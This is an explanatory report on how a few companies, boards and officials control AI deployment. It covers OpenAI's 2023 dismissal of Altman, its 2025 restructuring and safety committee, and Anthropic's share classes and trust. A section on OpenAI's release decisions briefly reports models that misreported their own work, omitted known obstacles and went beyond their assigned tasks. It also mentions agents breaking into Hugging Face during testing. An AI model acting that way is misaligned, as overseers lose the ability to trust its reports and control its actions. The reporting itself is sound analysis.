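# Concentration of control over AI deployment by small groups in companies and governments

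## What control over AI deployment means and who holds it

Control over AI deployment is the power to decide how people and organisations use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Deployment means putting a system to use, whether by releasing it to the public, giving access to chosen users, or running it inside the company that built it. The heads, founders and trustees of a few companies hold most of this power, along with the officials who regulate those companies or buy from them. These companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX) are the largest in the West, and China has several of its own.

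An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by running it through billions of stored numbers called weights, or parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Training means adjusting the weights, often over months, until the model behaves as its developer wants. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives a chatbot before the user's first message. Retraining a large model takes a team and a lot of hardware, but one employee with the right permissions can rewrite a system prompt in minutes.

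Disputes over deployment mostly concern one of six decisions:

- What to train a model to do. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse help with weapons, or to favour its owner's politics.
- When to release it. A company can hold a finished model back for months of testing, or hurry it out ahead of a rival's.
- Who gets access. A developer whose model is good at finding security flaws can hand it to a few chosen firms and withhold it from everyone else.
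- Which uses to allow. Anthropic has been in dispute with the US government over limits on military use, a conflict that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* lists among the company's troubles.
- When to stop. After a serious failure, somebody has to choose between withdrawing the model, pausing work on its successor and carrying on.
- What to disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the parameter counts of several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

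Control over AI deployment includes the power to make a deployment decision, to block it, and to find out about it and remove those responsible. Different people often hold these powers. For example, a chief executive may decide to use a new model inside the company, the board may have the right to forbid it, and the public may hear of it only months later, if at all.

### Formal and effective control

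Formal control is the legal right to make or block a decision, as set out in a company's charter or a country's statutes. Effective control is the practical ability to get one's way, with or without that right. The distinction comes from economics, where Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the two formal and real authority. They pointed out that shareholders have limited control over their directors, that top executives may dominate those directors, and that the executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. They added that a country's president actually controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

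Their explanation is information. Take a board that holds the right to decide and a chief executive who proposes projects. With effort, the board learns what every option is worth with probability *E*; the executive does so with probability *e*. An informed board picks its own favourite, worth *B* to it. An uninformed board approves whatever an informed executive proposes, because choosing blind could turn out worse, and because the executive's favourite is still worth some fraction *α* of *B* to the board on average. If learning costs the board *g*(*E*), its expected payoff is

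*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*).

The executive therefore gets the final say with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. If the board informs itself on one decision in five and the executive on nine in ten, the executive's choice prevails 72% of the time, even though the board always has the right to overrule it. The board's choice prevails 20% of the time, and in the other 8% neither knows enough to act.

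In this model, the better-informed party gains even more control when superiors have too much to oversee, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors must all agree before they can intervene. These conditions are fairly common in frontier AI. A part-time director who receives a long technical safety report a few days before a launch is in much the same position as the model's uninformed board.

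Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that, besides information, bargaining power or an organisation's wish to keep key people may determine who prevails. These factors could matter more than information at an AI developer, since researchers can leave for a rival and investors can withhold money. The report later considers how far theories of ordinary firms and states apply to AI developers.

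### Accountability and capture

Finding out about a decision and removing the people behind it are matters of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can include fines, dismissal, a veto or a publicly ruined career, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman who can only expose a failure still counts as a forum if a parliament can then act on the findings.

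According to Bovens, accountability requires the possibility of consequences as well as the provision of information, so transparency alone is not enough. Published documents help a forum that already has the power to act, but do little where no such forum exists. He also treats accountability as happening after the fact, so consulting the public beforehand does not count as accountability, though it may make a decision more legitimate.

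Much of what AI companies offer the public does not meet this standard of accountability. A company that voluntarily publishes a safety report on tests it chose itself informs the public, but it does not have to answer to anyone in particular for the report's contents. The report becomes part of an accountability relationship once a regulator can demand information the company left out and punish false statements.

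Capture occurs when a narrow group steers an institution meant to serve the public towards the group's own interests. An agency that tests AI models could be captured if it drew its staff, data and ideas of acceptable risk from the companies it tests. The same could happen to a charitable foundation that controls a company if its trustees came to depend on the executives they oversee. Close contact between companies and officials does not prove capture, since regulators need a source of technical knowledge. This report discusses the evidence alongside the White House accord.

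### Decisions against the public interest

People disagree in good faith about what the public interest in AI is, so it is hard to say when a small group has decided against it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are an example. In the summer of 2026, at least 32 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter asking US policymakers not to restrict these models. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) reports that Anthropic neither signed nor publicly supported the letter, and has argued that more capable models need stronger safeguards. Both positions can be defended on public-interest grounds, though each also suits the business of at least some of the companies that hold it. Someone who calls either position "against the public interest" is therefore mostly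 restating their own view.

Two narrower complaints require less agreement. One is that a decision benefits the people who make it at others' expense, as when a chief executive rushes out a poorly tested model to raise the price of a share sale and users bear the risk. The other is that nobody affected can contest the decision, whatever its merits. Often only one of these complaints applies. If a company loses significant revenue by withholding a dangerous model, it has not enriched itself, but a hospital that wanted the model for its own security may have nowhere to appeal. A company that lobbies openly for a subsidy is serving itself, but legislators can refuse and voters can replace them.

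A small group can also decide well. It may know more than any legislature, act faster, and accept losses that ordinary shareholders would not. Anthropic makes this case in the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, where it describes its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A prospectus is meant to sell shares, so it is not a neutral source on a company's founders. The Reuters account in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* presents the company's structure as insulation from investor pressure. Aghion and Tirole argue more generally that people who know nobody will overrule them have more reason to inform themselves. But in their model, the principal, who delegates the decision, loses control over which project goes ahead, and the loss grows as the two sides' aims diverge. Even if Anthropic's founders are good stewards today, outsiders need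 some way to notice if that changes, and to act on it.

### Why so few hold these powers

The most obvious cause of concentrated control is the price of computing power, or compute, which includes the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's compute bill for January to June 2026 was $8.95 billion, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it paid in the same months of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that most of the 2026 bill, at least $5.9 billion, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models rather than to serving customers. A new competitor would have to raise money on that scale before it had much to sell.

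Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. It expressed the estimates in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
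| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million, so the five would have had a little over a third of it. This comparison is rough, but it agrees with a separate Epoch AI analysis, which found that the top developers probably do not use most AI compute, though their share may grow much larger within a few years.

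Ownership of AI hardware is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, partly from competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* notes that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Anthropic has told prospective investors that its big cloud partners increasingly regard it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX's AI arm, under a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice from early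 2027, Tom's Hardware reports. A supplier in that position has no formal control over what Anthropic trains or releases, but it has effective control because it could slow both.

Skill is harder to count. Stanford HAI listed 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which industry alone produced 87 and academia alone produced one. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11. These numbers reflect money at least as much as skill, but money and skill reinforce each other because people learn to train very large models mainly by doing it. Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in the Indian Express, observe that universities helped create modern AI but now increasingly depend on private gatekeepers for advanced models, compute and important datasets.

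Secrecy also concentrates control. Developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University. Outsiders know even less about models that companies have not yet released. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios (2026) in September that much more capable models were coming soon, a claim outsiders had little way to check, and said, "Take our word for it." Regulators, and even a company's own part-time directors, cannot object to the use of a model if they have no means of checking its abilities.

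Open-weight models weaken a developer's control over deployment. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, and from then on it could no longer decide who used the model, for what, or when they should stop. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones at about four months since January 2026. A gap that short limits how long any company can restrict access to a given ability. But Moonshot alone decided what to train Kimi K3 to do and when to release it, and at 2.8 trillion parameters, the model is too large for most people to run on their own hardware.

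### Warnings from company heads, and their critics

Sam Altman, one of the people who hold these powers, told the podcaster David Senra on 23 August 2026 that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, with everyone else losing any say in how it changes society. He wanted the public to steer the technology. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reports that Altman also fears AI escaping human control, but thinks this fear could itself lead to concentrated control, because people who feel a need to protect the world may persuade others to trade liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a criticism of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who favours stronger government regulation. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* mentions the same interpretation, though Altman names nobody in the quoted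 remarks.

Altman sounded less concerned in an earlier interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, which The Singju Post transcribed. He said he "used to worry" a lot about AI concentrating power in a few people or companies, but had come to worry less. His position is also awkward, since OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed and an argument against regulation suits its business. Still, in a later podcast interview, which NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"* covers, he said it would not be good for OpenAI alone to have the technology, and that several companies with different approaches would serve society better.

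More companies would mean more people making decisions, but it would not by itself let outsiders inspect those decisions or remove the people making them, the way voters can dismiss a government. It may also make each company less able to slow down. Altman holds that safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of training, resigned from Anthropic saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Some current Anthropic researchers publicly echoed parts of his concern. Starting from his resignation, Sharma and Monalisa ask why the pace still depends largely on firms competing for capital and advantage if the companies themselves believe that the consequences could be civilisational.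 They argue that a company can see the danger and still conclude that it cannot slow down because a competitor will not.

Anthropic's prospectus supports their point about competitive pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer who follows the industry, concludes that the company will not slow its most advanced work alone and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. If no developer will slow down alone, a binding pause needs an authority over all of them. That authority would hold two of the six powers, over release and stopping, for the whole industry. Altman's warning about liberty and safety applies to it as much as to any company.

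## OpenAI: the dismissal of Sam Altman and the restructuring of 2025

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and four days later agreed to take him back. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, and no shareholder could overrule it, but it backed down because it needed its staff and its largest investor more than they needed it. The affair set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. That effort ended in October 2025 with new rules on who may stop a release.

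### A company under a charity's control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power this took, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could accept investors' money. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary, and investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their stake for the earliest investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

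The nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to its mission and none to investors. OpenAI warned investors in writing that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no board seat and no vote on who ran the company.

Six people sat on the board that November, and any four of them could dismiss the chief executive. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

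### 17 to 21 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. OpenAI's announcement (2023) described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. The board said, without giving examples, that it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*). Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day, and three more people followed, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

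On Saturday, investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. They and the staff had reason to hurry because the dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares, which would have turned many employees' paper wealth into cash. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was about to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Also on Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices.

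Altman returned to the offices on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati had by then sided with Altman, and that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch and OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shortly before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

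The employees' letter came out on Monday 20 November. Its signatories threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him and Brockman, and said Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a job. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700 by the evening. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it.

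Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman made concessions. He and Brockman came back without board seats, and Altman agreed to an independent review of what had happened. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the review ended.

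### Why the board lost

The review, by the law firm WilmerHale, concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). WilmerHale also found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not made dismissal necessary and that the board had dismissed him without warning its main partners or hearing his side. The new directors, who owed their seats to the settlement, had commissioned the review, and OpenAI published only a summary.

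Toner gave her account on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had more than once given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If her account is right, the board's distrust of Altman is hard to separate from concerns about safety. Part-time directors learn about a company's safety work mainly from its executives, so a board that stops believing its chief executive can no longer oversee safety, even if no particular model worries it.

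Toner's complaint is close to Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a badly informed board ends up approving whatever its executives propose. But poor information does not explain why the board lost after it acted. A better explanation is an organisation's wish to keep its key people, a factor that Aghion and Tirole leave to a footnote. OpenAI's value lay in its staff, its models and its computing power. Microsoft supplied the computing power and held a broad licence to the models, and after Nadella's offer it stood to get the staff as well. The directors could have kept their legal rights over the company, but it might have had almost no staff left.

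The directors could have held out against the employees' threat to join Microsoft. Some employees later told Business Insider that they had never wanted to work there, and moving 700 people would have taken Microsoft months. But the directors needed allies to hold out, and they had told staff, investors and Microsoft almost nothing about their reasons for dismissing Altman. Even their first choice of interim chief executive turned against them. If the board had presented evidence on the Friday, it might have kept the support of some staff, but with a large share sale at stake, it might still have lost.

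Altman's return was not obviously a mistake. More than 700 employees overruled four directors, which looks like less concentrated control. Many of the employees presumably thought the board had acted recklessly, or were loyal to Altman. But they also had a large financial interest in the outcome and were no more accountable to the public than the directors were. The people the nonprofit existed to serve had no part in the decision.

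### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI's first plan for a new structure would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, also investigated. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Jennings had authority because, under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". After pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. Bonta then told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the revised plan in court.

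Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The cap on profits is gone. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27%. The foundation's power over the company does not depend on the size of its stake. It holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. (Anthropic's trust has a comparable right over a majority of that company's board.)

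The attorneys general attached conditions. California Department of Justice (2025) set out its terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's largely match them:

- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. It can order changes, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
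- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings and must receive whatever information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given on safety. The chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.
- Within a year, at least one more foundation director must stay off the company's board.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors.
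- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction of its own rights. The state can hire experts to examine such a plan at the foundation's expense.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year. The company must also report publicly on its mission at least once a year.

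These terms create a forum in Bovens's sense, which the 2023 board lacked. The attorneys general can question OpenAI, and California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. Both attorneys general are elected, so voters in two states have an indirect say in who supervises the company. But the memorandum gives California only notice of a change of control, not a veto, so an attorney general who objected would probably have to persuade a judge within about three weeks. The foundation also keeps control only as long as it holds its Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the foundation's own board decide whether to give them up.

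The new structure is weaker than the old one in one respect. In 2023, the people in charge had no duty to investors. Now the company's directors must weigh investors' returns in every decision except those about safety and security, and the memorandum defines neither term. Shortening testing to launch before a competitor is plainly a safety decision, but it is less clear whether the exception covers making a chatbot more engaging or selling it to a police force.

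### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy the company wrote itself and last revised substantially in April 2025, sets out how it should decide whether to release a model. OpenAI tests each new model for dangerous abilities in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and compares the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and building working attacks on them, all without human help. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) notes that at this level the framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release, and calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones.

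An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker points out that the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision. The advisers are senior employees appointed by the company's leadership, so they depend on the person they advise. The Safety and Security Committee can then review the decision and, under the agreements of 2025, block it. The US government can also intervene, as it did when it put limits on GPT-5.6.

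GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed it by some weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 1 September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would first release the model to a small group of users, including the US government, and widen access as it gained confidence. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release and called Astra the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed".

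Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On Monday 28 September, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI said it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

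These faults concern how a model behaves, whereas the framework's thresholds measure what it can do. OpenAI's next steps suggest that behaviour was the deciding factor. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model of the same generation that also meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The company described Terra as more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations. So somebody at OpenAI probably judged GPT-6.1 Astra by a standard of conduct that the thresholds do not include.

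Who made that decision is not public. Jain explained it, but Rai, ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) all attribute it to OpenAI as a whole. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate had the final say. Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development, so he may well have agreed with the safety staff, or they may have settled the matter before it reached him. The committee could also have insisted on holding the model back, but none of these reports mentions that it did, and it would have had no need to if the executives had already decided to do so.

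The 2025 agreements have passed a real test only if the committee blocked a model that Altman wanted to sell; if the executives shelved it themselves, the committee's power over them is still untested. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish the committee's decisions, so the public might not learn of a veto, or of a case where the committee considered one and backed down.

OpenAI also gave up fairly little by holding the model back. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which discusses OpenAI's safety documentation for the replacement, notes that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.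 The newer model may still be much better than the one OpenAI scrapped, but outsiders cannot tell how strict OpenAI's standard for release was in September or whether it was the same in November.

A company may keep using a model after shelving its release. ITPro reports that OpenAI did not say whether it would continue testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, and that the recent incidents with OpenAI's agents had mostly happened during internal evaluations rather than customer use. The committee also oversees model development, so it could presumably restrict such tests, but the memorandum is most explicit about its power over releases.

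### Whether the committee could hold out

Some of the restructuring's opponents thought the new terms improved oversight. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise public letters urging the attorneys general to block the plan. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Hedley nonetheless saw two "silver linings": the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the committee's power to halt a deployment. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the protections stronger than those in earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

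The committee can also be expected to do more than the board of 2023, because delaying one model by two months threatens much less than dismissing a popular chief executive, which put everything the staff had built at risk. Hardly anyone would resign over such a delay, so the committee could use its power several times without provoking a revolt. If the executives ignored it, it could turn to two attorneys general who already have a written agreement to enforce.

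When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The dismissal of Altman was arguably one attempt to impose those values, but its failure supports his conclusion. The pressures that defeated the board have also grown, because employees and investors would lose far more from a long halt today. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, more than 14 times the figure in the 2023 share sale, and plans to list its shares in 2027.

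A more specific problem is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. Altman belonged to both boards when the restructuring took effect. To replace the company's leadership, these directors might have to vote themselves out of a seat. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the duties they owe to each board, but this seems unlikely to change how many of them vote.

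Even with separate boards, the foundation would still have a financial interest in the company. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26% stake is worth about $325 billion, before any dilution from new investment. A foundation director with no tie to the company might still hesitate to halt a release if doing so would cost the foundation billions of dollars for future grants. The mission-only rule forbids committee members to consider this, but it would be very hard to prove that one of them had.

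Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that legal structure makes much difference. Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have quite different legal forms, and argues that all three put money before mission when the two conflict, because they have to keep raising capital. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample, though a weak one. A stronger one would be a long delay to a model that OpenAI could not replace, while a competitor took its customers.

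Paul Christiano's appointment to the foundation's board in September 2026 may make the board better informed. Christiano once led OpenAI's research on aligning language models and helped develop the technique of training them on human feedback. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He joined shortly before the deadline for a second director who serves only the foundation, and his appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's version of that condition. California's version refers to a "current" director, so it is less clear that a newcomer counts. Christiano and Kolter can both judge a technical safety report for themselves, which few of the 2023 directors could. But their access to board papers helps only if the papers are complete, and the 2023 board complained that Altman had not been candid with it.

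Outsiders have less information. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies have to disclose so little that it is hard to judge how well they are governed. Journalists learned of GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI chose to tell them.

Elon Musk asked the courts to undo the restructuring. He had co-founded OpenAI and given it about $38 million in its early years, and he argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave the money. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome. On 18 May 2026 a jury found for OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. The verdict left the new structure intact, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California were the outsiders best placed to enforce it.

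## Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' share

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its board. Its seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its structure, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that it could.

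Anthropic has since given its founders a special share of their own. When the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, that share carried just over half of the general shareholder vote. A trust now picks four of the seven directors, and the founders can pick the other three.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also consider the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock:

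| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
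| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023, holds the only Class T share. The share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Founder LLC holds the only Class F share. Its members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The share's votes grow with the number of Class A shares, so Anthropic cannot dilute them by issuing more stock. If the Class A shares have *V* votes in total, the Class F share has *F* votes, where

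*F* / (*F* + *V*) = 0.501, so *F* ≈ 1.004 × *V*.

After the listing, each founder also owns roughly 240 million Class A shares, or 3.2% of that class, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That implies there are about 7.5 billion Class A shares in total, and that the founders' single Class F share carries slightly more than 7.5 billion votes.

Each founder's Class A shares carry another 1.6% of the general vote. Together with the Class F shares, these give the seven founders about 61.3% of the vote. The founders own only about a tenth of the company, judging by Lichtenberg's report that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of it.

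Founders of technology companies often keep extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's arrangement is unusual because the founders' majority does not let them choose most of the board.

### The smallest group that can fill the board

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct it. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, adds that some decisions need more than a majority. When the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so this rule would matter mainly if some founders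 abstained or an even number remained.

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October 2026. Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the trust does not specify how many trustees must agree to elect or remove a director. If a majority is required, three trustees must agree, whether the majority is of the four serving trustees or of all five seats.

On that assumption, seven people (three trustees and four founders) can choose the whole board. The three trustees alone can choose four of the seven directors, a majority that can replace the chief executive.

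The group could shrink as founders leave. The Class F share remains in place as long as three founders remain in Founder LLC, and two of those three would make a majority, so five people could then choose the whole board. If fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors the trust does not choose. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL.com, the board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a structure companies once used to slow hostile takeovers.

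Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. The trust already has more legal power over the board than the founders do, so his forecast is about who controls the company in practice. The founders manage it day to day, while the trustees only choose some of its directors.

### How trustees get their seats and what they learn

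Anthropic's board, which included founders, chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Under the rules Anthropic announced in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, with no vote for shareholders, employees or public officials. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether anyone can remove a trustee before the term ends.

The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

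Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, both known for their work on AI risk, were among the first trustees. Christiano has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. After both had left, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that it would be worrying if no AI safety experts replaced them. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

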